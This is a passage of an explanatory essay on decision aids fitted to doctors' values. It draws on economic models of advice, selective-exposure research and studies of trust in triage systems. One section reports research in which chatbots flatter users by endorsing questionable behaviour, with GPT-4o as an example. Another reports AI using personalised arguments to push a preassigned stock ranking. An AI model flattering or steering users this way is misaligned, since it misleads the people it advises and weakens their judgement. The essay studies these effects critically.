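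### Data that would separate them

The most common solution is to assume that people's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. This makes values easy to calculate, but it is also why Dr Lind's mistake was treated as a preference.

A better approach is to ask for her estimate of the risk before each decision and compare it with what happened. If 20% of the young patients she gives a 10% risk turn out to be sick, she is underestimating their risk. If she starts treating at a stated risk of 10%, that is her threshold. The main difficulty is that a patient she neither tests nor treats may be sick without anyone recording it. She might also lower her stated estimate to justify a decision she has already made.

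A developer can also give her written cases that state the risk, some with young patients and some with older ones, and ask only whether she would treat. If she treats patients in both groups when the risk is above 10%, the difference in her practice probably comes from how she estimates risk. If she still requires a 20% risk for young patients, she may think treatment works less well for them, or she may care less about curing them. Further questions could show which explanation is right, but someone would still have to decide whether an aid should respect a preference for curing older patients.

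Another option is to **observe her on tasks where the goal is already known**. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players. Researchers can safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so the choice of where to serve reveals what the server believes about the chances of winning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes how Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Dr Lind could similarly diagnose old cases with confirmed answers and be scored only on accuracy. This helps if she makes the same mistakes in the exercise as on the ward.

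**Observing her in a second environment** is less promising. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can pin down a person's rewards, apart from a constant. But the proof assumes that the person understands how both environments work. If Dr Lind underestimates young patients' risk by half in two hospitals, her choices in the second will repeat the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) drops the assumption of correct beliefs and sets out to estimate a person's rewards, their beliefs and the true probabilities together. Such a method must still restrict the possible answers, because too many of them fit the same choices.

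Tsakas's more ingenious solution is to ask about a proxy, something in which the person has no stake. In a clinical version of one of his examples, Dr Lind hears that a colleague has diagnosed a clot, and that the colleague is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan whose diagnoses are pure noise. She then makes two bets on whether he is an expert, one that counts only if the patient turns out to have a clot and one that counts only if the patient doesn't. She cares about the patient, but once the patient's condition is settled she has no stake in whether the colleague was an expert, so her bets reveal her beliefs.

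Suppose the bets show that she would be 83% sure her colleague was an expert if there were a clot and 36% sure if there were not. The weighted average of these figures must equal the 50% she was told, so she must now put the chance of a clot at 30%. Bayes' rule then gives a 10% chance of a clot if he is a charlatan. A charlatan's diagnosis carries no information, so 10% was her belief before she heard it.

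The method is sound in theory, but it would require a doctor to make several careful bets for each kind of patient, and the basic version assumes that she reasons by Bayes' rule. A hospital would probably find it easier to record doctors' estimates and check them against outcomes.

### When the doctor and the aid make the same mistakes

An aid that has copied a doctor's mistakes will agree with her more often, but its agreement will be weaker evidence that she is right. Suppose a doctor and an aid each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases and each get 20 wrong, where a wrong answer is one that the doctor's own values would reject if she knew the facts. If their errors are independent, the aid will on average also be wrong in 20% of the cases the doctor gets wrong, or 4 cases. They will then agree on 68 cases, and about 6% of those shared answers will be wrong. If they share 15 errors instead,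 they will agree on 90 cases, and about 17% of those shared answers will be wrong.

| | Independent errors | 15 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Doctor wrong, aid right | 16 | 5 |
| Doctor right, aid wrong | 16 | 5 |
| Cases where they agree | 68 | 90 |
| Share of agreed cases that are wrong | 6% | 17% |

The aid is equally accurate in both columns. But with shared errors, the number of times it correctly contradicts the doctor falls from 16 to 5.

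The doctor is right 80% of the time on her own. If she treats the aid's agreement as independent support, she will be 94% sure whenever they agree. With 15 shared errors, she should be only 83% sure, which is 3 percentage points more than without the aid.

The aid with shared errors also wrongly contradicts the doctor less often, 5 times instead of 16. A busy doctor might reasonably prefer it if she can't tell an aid's good objections from its bad ones. In both columns, the doctor and the aid are each right in half of the cases where they disagree, so always following the aid would leave her at 80 correct answers.

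The benefit of an independent aid comes from knowing when to follow it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the loss from following an AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A doctor who always knew whether to follow the aid would get 96 cases right with the independent one, but at most 85 with the fitted one.

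Guo and colleagues also define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when it differs from their own judgement, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on it. The independent aid differs from the doctor's judgement in 32 of every 100 cases, and the aid that shares the doctor's mistakes differs in only 10. A hospital would therefore need about three times as many cases to measure how much its doctors rely on the second aid.

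### What economists say about like-minded advisers

Economists have long studied whether people should take advice from those who share their preferences. In several of their models, people should, but for reasons that apply only partly to software.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and has a stake in the decision. For example, an adviser who wants more treatment than the doctor does has a reason to exaggerate the risk. The doctor expects this and discounts what she hears. In equilibrium, the adviser can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and the reports can be more informative when the adviser's preferences are closer to the doctor's.

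In a standard numerical version, a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The doctor wants to choose a number that matches it, and the adviser wants her to choose a slightly higher one. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between her choice and that side's ideal. If the adviser's ideal is 0.1 higher than the doctor's, the adviser can credibly say only whether the quantity is above or below 0.3. If the gap is 0.01, the adviser can distinguish seven ranges. If it is 0.25 or more, nothing the adviser says is credible.

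The result depends on an adviser who chooses its words to influence the decision. But an ordinary risk calculator reports a 15% risk whatever the doctor does, so it doesn't need her values to be informative. The model is more relevant when the company behind an aid profits from certain decisions, as an insurer might. Even then, it gives only limited support to fitting, because letting the doctor adjust the aid's threshold would not remove the company's interest.

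The political scientist Randall Calvert made a different case for like-minded advice in 1985. He showed that a rational person with imperfect advisers should sometimes consult the one who shares their leaning, even if that adviser is no easier to consult and the person doesn't enjoy being agreed with. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. If an adviser who usually favours a policy unexpectedly warns against it, the warning carries information that the same warning from a neutral adviser would not.

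Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, analyse a simple model of this kind. Translated to the clinic, it might involve a doctor who thinks there is a 20% chance of a clot and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she is inclined not to treat. She can consult one of two aids:

- **The aid that leans towards "no clot"** always gives that answer when there is no clot, and gives it half the time when there is one. If it reports a clot, there certainly is one, and she changes her mind. Consulting it raises her chance of a correct decision from 80% to 90%.
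- **The aid that leans towards "clot"** always reports a clot when there is one, and does so half the time when there is none. When it reports a clot, the chance of one is only 33%, so she still doesn't treat. Its advice never changes her decision, and she stays at 80%.

The like-minded aid is more useful because its objections, though rare, are enough to change the decision. In general, a person should choose the contrary source only if it is sufficiently more reliable than the like-minded one, and a stronger initial opinion increases how much more reliable it must be.

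Montanari and Nunnari tested the model on 201 Americans who had to guess the colour of a ball. When the two sources were equally reliable, participants chose the like-minded one, the better choice under the model, in 66% to 70% of decisions. When the contrary source was more reliable, they chose the like-minded one only 24% of the time, even when their starting odds made it the better choice. They seem to have followed the more reliable source and largely ignored the odds. They had been told how reliable each source was, which a doctor choosing an aid may not know.

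Calvert's argument suits an aid fitted only to values. A doctor can dismiss a standard aid's objection as reflecting a different trade-off, but she can't say that of an aid that uses her own threshold. Its objection must come from a different assessment of the facts. However, Montanari and Nunnari's model also assumes that the friendly source has information of its own and never objects by mistake. An aid that copied Dr Lind's beliefs would fail to object just when she most needed it to, and any real aid will sometimes object by mistake.

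The same preference for like-minded advice can preserve a wrong belief. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) considers people who prefer advisers with similar views, when those advisers give only coarse information, such as a bare recommendation. Most of the advice these people receive will reinforce what they already think. In the clot example, the like-minded aid answers "no clot" 90% of the time, which lowers the doctor's estimate of the chance of a clot from 20% to 11%. Occasionally it reports a clot, and her estimate rises to 100%. These changes balance out on average if her initial 20% was right, but even if it was too low, most answers will still confirm her view.

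Suen also finds that the bias can become permanent if information is costly. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a new drug doesn't work, although it does. Her adviser answers "it doesn't work" half the time when a drug works and every time when it doesn't. Consulting the adviser once improves her chance of being right by 10 percentage points. If the answer is "it doesn't work", a second consultation would improve it by less than 6 points. If each consultation costs as much as a 7-point improvement is worth to her, she will consult once and stop. Half of the doctors in her position would therefore keep rejecting a drug that works.

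Cost can matter even when software answers in seconds, because checking an unwelcome answer may require another scan or a call to a colleague. Repeated questions are less useful than in this example, which treats each consultation as new evidence, because the same aid with the same patient record is likely to repeat its mistake. Coarseness depends on the design. If an aid shows an accurate probability, the doctor can apply her own threshold and doesn't need a like-minded aid. This supports the arrangement that Creel and her co-authors prefer. Patients in their focus groups also favoured it, according to Stanford HAI, and rejected designs that left the doctor out of the decision.

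Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, come closest to separating values from beliefs. Their decision-maker chooses among advisers who share her preferences but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees with her more has a stronger reason to look for evidence, but will also hide more of what he finds. Che and Kartik conclude that she should choose someone who disagrees with her at least a little. Their reason doesn't apply well to software, which doesn't need a disagreement to motivate it. Their conclusion still suits an aid, because an aid that has the doctor's values but makes its own estimates can correct mistakes that a copy of the doctor would repeat.

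A doctor may have trouble recognising such an aid as the better one. *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (Suen, 2008) models people who use their own beliefs to judge who is well informed. They rate those who think like them more highly and sort themselves into groups that each consider themselves superior. Of these models, it makes the fewest assumptions about the adviser, so it is easy to apply to software. Suppose the doctor who made 20 errors in 100 cases tested both aids against her own past answers. The aid that shares 15 of those errors would appear 90% accurate and the independent one 68%, although each is right 80% of the time.

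## Which aids people choose

In Suen's model, people judge advisers who think like them to be better informed. A doctor with several aids to choose from would therefore tend to pick one that shares her views, including the mistaken ones. Psychologists have studied this tendency for decades, mostly by watching what people choose to read. More recent experiments have used triage systems and chatbots.

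### Selective exposure

Selective exposure is the habit of choosing information that supports one's existing view over information that challenges it. In a typical experiment, participants make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract, and then choose articles from a list in which half the titles support their decision and half oppose it. In an early version, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more to a child's development, and could then hear a speech for either side. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that supported their view.

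Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers call a moderate effect. This is equivalent to choosing the agreeable one of two articles about 66% of the time. The table gives the same conversion for some of the conditions they compared.

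| Condition | Effect size | Chance of picking the agreeable article out of two |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Issue linked to the person's enduring values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not linked to them | 0.24 | 61% |
| Person has low confidence in their view | 0.45 | 69% |
| Person has high confidence in it | 0.23 | 60% |
| Agreeable information is more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73% |
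| Opposing information is more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |

Two of these comparisons are discouraging for fitted aids. The preference for agreement was about twice as strong on issues connected to people's values, such as abortion or how to raise children, and developers want to fit aids to decisions that involve values. The preference was also stronger among people who were unsure of their view. If the same holds for doctors, those who are unsure may be the least inclined to look for an independent opinion, even though they need one most.

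People preferred opposing information when it helped them with a task. For example, participants who expected to debate an issue wanted to know what the other side would argue. But this result comes from only 11 of the 300 groups of participants in the review. A personal stake in the outcome, such as a prize for the right answer or a risk to one's own health, did not reduce the preference for agreement. Doctors therefore may not seek out disagreement even when their decisions are important.

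Albarracín gave more hopeful examples to the Illinois News Bureau, her university's press office. People who love a house still have it inspected before buying, and people who like their surgeon may still get a second opinion before a major operation. Asking someone else is an established custom in both cases, so the buyer or patient doesn't have to go looking for a critic. A hospital could create a similar custom by routinely supplying an independent aid.

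These studies are limited evidence of how doctors would choose medical software. Most participants were university students, who showed a weaker preference for agreement than the few older or mixed groups did. They were also choosing articles whose conclusions they could guess from the titles, while a doctor chooses an aid that will make many recommendations, and she may know how accurate it is. In Montanari and Nunnari's experiment, where participants knew exactly how reliable each source was, most chose a contrary source when it was more reliable.

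### Which triage systems medics trust

In the Moment, the DARPA programme that fits triage systems to individual medics, tested the choice more directly. McVay and colleagues first measured how each of 64 military medical participants made triage decisions, then showed each one the decisions of several AI systems. One system was steered towards the available profile that best matched the participant, another towards the profile that matched least, and a third was an unsteered baseline. Participants rated how much they trusted each system.

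Medics' trust in a system rose modestly with alignment. The correlation was 0.23 when the profiles covered several attributes and 0.22 when they covered one. In both cases, alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

The participants' choices were much more lopsided. When they had to delegate to either an aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because a medic who trusts one system even slightly more than the other will pick it every time. The 85% therefore does not show how much the participants trusted either system.

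The study measured trust and willingness to delegate, not whether aligned systems led to better decisions. A medic who preferred the aligned system was choosing the one whose decisions were more like her own. That might be a sensible way to find a system with the right priorities, but she would make the same choice if the system had copied one of her bad habits.

The medics also did not have to choose between a system that shared their priorities and one that was better at judging injuries. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people often delegate to others whose values differ from theirs. For instance, they let a financial adviser invest their money despite fees they would rather not pay. This can be rational if the other person is good enough at the job.

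In another invented example with the doctors from the previous section, Dr Lind, whose threshold for treatment is 10%, has 100 patients, of whom 15 are sick. One aid uses her threshold but gives every patient the same 15% risk, so it recommends treating everyone. By her weights, that does 135 units of good and 85 of harm, a net gain of 50. Another aid uses Dr Moss's threshold of 20% but separates 25 patients with a 48% risk from 75 with a 4% risk. It recommends treating only the 25, of whom 12 are sick, which by Dr Lind's weights does 108 units of good and 13 of harm, a net gain of 95. By her own values, Dr Lind should prefer the second aid, even though it is fitted to Dr Moss.

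A smaller difference between the experiment and ordinary decision support is that the medics were choosing who would make a decision for them. Someone who delegates a decision wants it made as she would have made it, so it is reasonable for her to look for a delegate similar to herself. If she only asks for advice, she still makes the decision and can accept an adviser who sometimes disagrees with her.

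*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that the programme also ran, with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants made choices in simulated triage scenarios, then evaluated an AI's choices. When the AI's choice matched their own, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Some participants saw the AI's explanation automatically, others could open it with a button, and a third group got none. Explanations raised trust most among people who already agreed with the AI, so the researchers suggested that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it.

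That finding suggests that an aid may not win over a sceptical user by explaining itself. It is tentative, though, because the overall effect of having no explanation could easily have been due to chance. The participants were also inexperienced, and unlike trained medics, they may have had little basis for judging an explanation other than whether the AI agreed with them.

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial with the programme's tools, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), researchers measured medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics next reviewed the responses of a "lead medic", which they learned only afterwards was an AI. Its priorities matched or clashed with theirs, and they said whether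 they trusted it enough to delegate.

Hiding this kept the medics' opinions about AI from affecting their answers. But it also means that the trial measures trust in a like-minded colleague, and people may behave differently when they know they are dealing with software. Dstl's account gives no results, but it says that the question about favouring someone from a similar military background assumed comparable injuries. This makes the preference a tie-breaker and avoids the worst conflict with the Geneva rule.

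### The appeal of an agreeable chatbot

The triage systems in these studies agreed with the medics because researchers had fitted them to the medics' measured priorities, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with almost anyone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how common such sycophancy is and how it affects people.

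Researchers first tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected only cases in which the forum's users had decided that the person was in the wrong, yet the models sided with the person 51% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park provided no bins.

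Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with about 800 participants each. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticise what they had done.

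After discussing real conflicts, participants with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large in the first of the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

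People also rated the answers of the chatbot that agreed with them 9% to 15% better in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". Its agreement had a stronger effect on those who considered it more objective, which is a reason to worry about medical software, since it tends to look impartial.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement changed their view of the dispute just as much. A doctor who says she is skeptical of her aid's advice may therefore be more influenced by it than she thinks.

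These experiments show less about choice than the ratings might suggest. Each participant used only one version, so nobody chose between an agreeable chatbot and a critical one. The experiments also had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being told off. A doctor might be less resentful of an aid that disagrees about a prescription than of one that accuses her of treating a friend badly.

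User ratings matter because organisations often use them to choose software. If a hospital tried two aids and bought the one its doctors rated more highly, it could end up with the more agreeable one even if no doctor had asked for agreement. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that developers have little reason to remove a trait that makes users come back.

### Sharing a person's reasons or their decision

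An adviser can agree with someone by recommending the option she prefers or by arguing from the values she holds, and it can do either without the other. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to find out which kind of agreement people want.

In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas, with answers from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In one dilemma, the participant must choose between going to a close friend Maya's birthday party and staying at home to prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant whose questionnaire showed that they valued caring for others more than achievement, the three advisers were as follows.

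| What the adviser shares with the participant | Its recommendation | Its reason | Share of choices across all eight dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and decision | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home and prepare | Caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself, so that the friendship lasts | 40% |

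The most popular adviser argued from the participant's values but recommended the other option. It led the fully agreeing adviser by 8 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people who ask for advice may want to hear an alternative, as long as it starts from something they care about. If so, people want more from an adviser than the selective exposure studies suggest, and doctors might welcome an aid that used their values to argue against their first choice.

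However, there is a simpler explanation for these figures. Two of the three advisers always recommended the option that the questionnaire pointed to, so participants who preferred that option had two advisers to choose from, while the rest had only one. Suppose that participants ignored the reasons and picked an adviser who recommended what they would have done anyway, and that the questionnaire predicted their preference correctly 60% of the time. The 60% would divide between two advisers, about 30% each, and the remaining 40% would all choose the third. The actual results were 31%, 29% and 40%.

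The experiment cannot rule out a preference for agreement, because the researchers inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. The inference could be wrong, since someone who cares about friends may still skip a party. Participants may also have found the reasons hard to tell apart. When Park and colleagues asked a separate group to compare answers that gave different reasons for the same recommendation, the average rating was 3 on a scale from 1 (the same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons). If the reasons are ignored, 60% of choices went to an adviser that recommended the option favoured by the participant's values, which is consistent with such a preference.

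In the next part of the study, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment, screening job candidates or dividing a donation between charities, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. The preference for the adviser that shared only their reasons disappeared. Compared with the first part, choices shifted by 13 percentage points towards the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision, but no adviser was reliably ahead of the others. Park and colleagues think that people may care more about an adviser's decisions once it has a concrete role. The simpler explanation predicts the same change, because participants could no longer pick the recommendation they liked.

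Participants in this part could also refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. McVay and colleagues' medics did not have this option in their forced choices, so in some of the cases where they chose the aligned system, they might have preferred not to delegate at all.

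All of these choices were hypothetical, and the participants were ordinary internet users with no professional duty to anyone in the dilemmas. The researchers selected the eight dilemmas from a pool of 200 because each involved two sharply opposed values, which they found to be uncommon. The preference for the adviser that shared only the participant's reasons was stronger when the conflict was between concern for others and personal success than when it was between independence and security or conformity. It is hard to say which of these conflicts a doctor's choice between two treatments resembles more.

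In an exploratory analysis, participants with the strongest preferences between the competing values were the most likely to do without an adviser. They turned down every adviser in 17% of consultations, compared with 5% among those with the weakest preferences, and insisted on writing their own messages 41% of the time, compared with 16%. People with firm values may see the least need for a fitted aid, even though they have the most to gain from one that respects those values.

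## How far people follow an aid that resembles them

A medic might choose a triage system because it shares her priorities and then overrule it half the time. Her patients are affected by how much she relies on it, which can differ from how much she says she trusts it. For instance, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of the social barriers to asking an expert.

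### Solomon's baseball experiment

The clearest evidence that configuring an aid makes people follow it comes from Solomon (2015), *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, in which 168 people predicted the scores of 12 past Major League Baseball games. They saw detailed statistics but not the teams' names, and an aid then offered its own prediction. Predicting the exact score earned 20 points. Participants lost a point for each run by which they missed a team's total, and another ten for picking the wrong winner.

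Before each game, 49 of the participants could choose up to five of 27 statistics, such as home runs, for the aid to emphasise. Their choices had no effect, because Solomon had fixed the recommendations in advance and everyone received the same 12. Eight gave the exact score, while the other four named the wrong winner and were worth only 5 points each. Participants knew that the aid averaged 15 points and that its quality varied.

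The other 119 participants used the same aid with its settings already chosen and locked. In a study published in 2014, Solomon had also given one group preset settings, and they might have followed the aid less simply because they disliked those settings. This time, all participants first rated how useful each statistic would be. Solomon then matched each person in the locked group with the participant whose ratings were most similar among those who had configured the aid themselves, and gave them that participant's settings.

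Participants who had configured the aid agreed with its choice of winner about 7 percentage points more often than the locked group did (margin of error 1 to 13 points). Solomon uses the term "customization bias" for people's tendency to agree more with an aid's advice, good or bad, because they configured the aid themselves. Participants who configured the aid accepted more of its poor recommendations, while the locked group rejected more of the good ones. These mistakes roughly balanced out, and the groups' total scores did not differ significantly.

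Solomon did not ask people for their own prediction before showing them the aid's, so some of the agreement was probably coincidence. But both groups saw the same recommendations, so coincidence should have affected them about equally. Choosing the settings may also have made people study the statistics more closely. That would explain why they agreed more with the good recommendations, but they should then have agreed less with the poor ones.

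Solomon points out that extra agreement would help people whose aid was highly reliable. But in this game, participants averaged 14.9 points and would have earned 15 by copying the aid every time, so they had almost nothing to gain from following it more.

### Why configuring the aid raised agreement

Solomon found little evidence that the gap in agreement arose because people thought they had improved the aid. Before each recommendation, he asked participants how many points they expected the aid to earn and how likely they thought it was to pick the right winner. The two groups' expectations did not differ significantly, and in his analysis they accounted for almost none of the gap.

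In Solomon's second experiment, people who expected more of the aid followed it more, whether its advice was good or poor. He told some participants that the aid averaged 18 points and had complete data, and others that it averaged 12 points and had errors in its data. He also showed the first group settings that baseball fans tend to approve of, and the second group settings they don't. The recommendations again averaged 15 points for everyone, and nobody could change the settings. Customization bias therefore seems to be separate from the effect of expectations. A hospital could tell its doctors exactly how accurate an aid was and still find that those who had configured it followed it more.

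Confirmation bias is another possible explanation. Suppose a participant decides that the away team will win because it has the better pitcher, and sets the aid to emphasise pitching. If the aid then picks the away team, she may take this as support for her view, even though her own setting favoured that team. Solomon's 2014 study seemed to fit this explanation. People who had configured the aid agreed with it more when the team it picked was also stronger on the statistics they had chosen.

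In the 2015 experiment, the same pattern was about as strong in the locked group, whose participants could not have chosen statistics to suit their first impressions. Solomon suggests that people instead assume an aid is right because it behaves consistently with its settings.

This result weakens the confirmation explanation but does not rule it out. The comparison between the groups was imprecise and could have missed a modest difference. Solomon also did not record people's first impressions, so he could not check whether they chose settings to match them. Two of his other suggestions remain untested. People may value advice more if they worked to produce it, much as they value furniture they assembled themselves, or the work may leave them too tired to examine the advice closely.

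After the game, participants who had configured the aid rated their control over its accuracy 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, though they had no such control. They also rated the aid as more important to their decisions but not as significantly more accurate, so a survey of perceived accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The matching method required the configuring group to go first, so Solomon could not fully randomize the groups, although he found no meaningful differences between them. Participants also learned their scores only at the end, whereas a doctor sometimes finds out that an aid was wrong and can become more careful.

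### When the settings have a real effect

Solomon's third experiment avoided some of these problems. Participants used an aid that recommended forms of exercise, and its settings changed what it recommended. Over ten rounds, they chose activities to suit preferences that Solomon had assigned, and saw their score after each round. When recommendations were equally good, the odds that participants would follow one were about 1.7 times as high if they had configured the aid. Because these participants had real control, Solomon argues that the bias does not depend on an illusion of control.

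Another group saw two lists of recommendations side by side, one based on the settings they had chosen and one that ignored those settings. When they picked an activity that appeared on only one list, it came from their own list 79% of the time. The comparison did not adjust for the quality of the lists, so people may have preferred their own partly because it was better. But showing the second list also did not detectably reduce their agreement with the first. If a hospital showed a doctor a standard recommendation beside one fitted to her values, she might mostly ignore the standard one.

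Agreement among people who saw only their configured list rose for several rounds and then gradually declined. The bias may therefore fade as people gain experience with an aid, though ten rounds are too few to tell. No group with an aid scored better than a group without one.

Other research also gives little reason to think that adjusting an aid improves decisions. Solomon describes an experiment by Kottemann and Davis with a spreadsheet for financial forecasting. People who could adjust its inputs were more confident than people with a locked version, but performed no better. A conference poster, *Examining the Effects of Experience and Customization on Decision Aid Use* (2018), reports that hiring managers made poorer selections when they could modify their decision aid. Managers may be particularly tempted to adjust an aid until it favours the candidate they already like, but the poster's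 summary does not establish that this was the reason.

### Similar values, trust and reliance

One group of Solomon's participants followed their aid more than the other group did, although it was no more like them than the other group's aid. Experiments on value similarity test whether actual or perceived resemblance itself affects how far people follow an aid.

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, gave 89 people a questionnaire about their values and then an imaginary mission to rescue a hostage from a building. Five AI agents took turns advising each participant. All reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but each added remarks that expressed different values. One agent promoted the participant's two most important values, the next the third and fourth, and so on down to the least important pair.

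Participants trusted an agent more if they thought it shared their values. The rank correlation between perceived similarity and trust was 0.46, and in a simple regression, perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. When choosing an agent to enter a building with, more than 72% of participants picked the one they had rated highest on similarity and trust.

However, the attempt to control similarity failed. Participants rated the agent with their third- and fourth-ranked values as more similar to them than the agent with their top two. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore analysed only the similarity that participants perceived. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, because someone who trusts an agent for other reasons may assume that it shares her values. It may also explain why the relationship looks so much stronger than in DARPA's triage study, which used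 measured rather than perceived similarity.

The failure shows that an aid can match a person's questionnaire answers without seeming like-minded to them. Mehrotra and colleagues measured trust and choice of agent but not reliance, meaning whether people acted on the advice.

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people rely more on an AI that shares their values in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* Participants decided dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. Some got no recommendations, while others got them from an AI with ethical values similar to their own or from one with dissimilar values. When the AI disagreed with them, people were more likely to change their decision if its values were similar to theirs. But the dissimilar AI had a larger effect on decisions overall.

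People deferred more often to the similar AI, but perceived similarity did not explain why. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the effect to the values displayed in the AI's recommendations. This is nearly the reverse of the hostage experiment, where perceived similarity predicted trust but the designed similarity did not work as intended. Both results can be right if feeling similar to an adviser affects what people say about it, while a record of reasonable-looking recommendations affects whether they follow it. Neither experiment tested that explanation directly.

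### Personalised arguments and visible values

An aid can also tailor its arguments to the user without changing its recommendation. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. The companies' names were hidden, and real market data supported more than one reasonable order. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own choice.

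Rahman and colleagues varied two kinds of personalisation separately. For some participants, the AI matched its manner of speaking to their personality. For some, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and personal circumstances. It might stress steady earnings to a cautious investor and growth to an ambitious one. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

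Matching the style of speech did not reliably change people's rankings, but adapting the arguments raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced. However, their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence and likeability were not detectably higher, and they were no more willing to use it again.

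This AI worked much like the adviser that Park and colleagues found most popular in everyday dilemmas, which argued from a person's own values for the option those values did not favour. The stock experiment suggests that such an adviser can be persuasive as well as popular. That would be useful if the adviser had good grounds for its recommendation, but the researchers had assigned the recommendation in advance, and personalised arguments still moved people towards it. Participants who started furthest from the AI's ranking had the most room to move, and they moved the most even though they rated its advice as less correct. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise also seemed easier to influence.

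Information about an AI's values can instead make people rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday while an AI suggested text. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about subjects such as religion, security and trust from the World Values Survey, an international poll.

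Seeing the AI's values reduced reliance by 20% on average. Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the finished text that the AI had written. Adding the participant's own values to the chart did not reduce reliance further, although the researchers had expected it to because it would make the differences easier to see. Participants put more unique text into their essays only when the chart showed the AI's values alone.

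Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart seems to have worked more as a general warning that the AI had a point of view than as a guide to which suggestions to reject. A similar notice on a medical aid might make a doctor more careful, but possibly about its good advice too.

This finding seems to conflict with one of Solomon's. In his exercise experiment, people who felt they understood the aid's logic followed it more, even after he adjusted for the quality of its recommendations. Learning how an aid works may therefore make people follow it either more or less. One possible reason is that participants in the two studies learned different things. Gao and colleagues' chart presented the AI as having values of its own, which might not match the user's, while Solomon's participants reported how sensible the aid's suggestions seemed to them. The difference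 in tasks may also matter, since a person may not want a machine to write about her favourite holiday even if it writes well. If the first explanation is right, a doctor may be reassured by an aid that displays her own values, but the same display of somebody else's values would make her wary.

### Opposing advice from a similar aid

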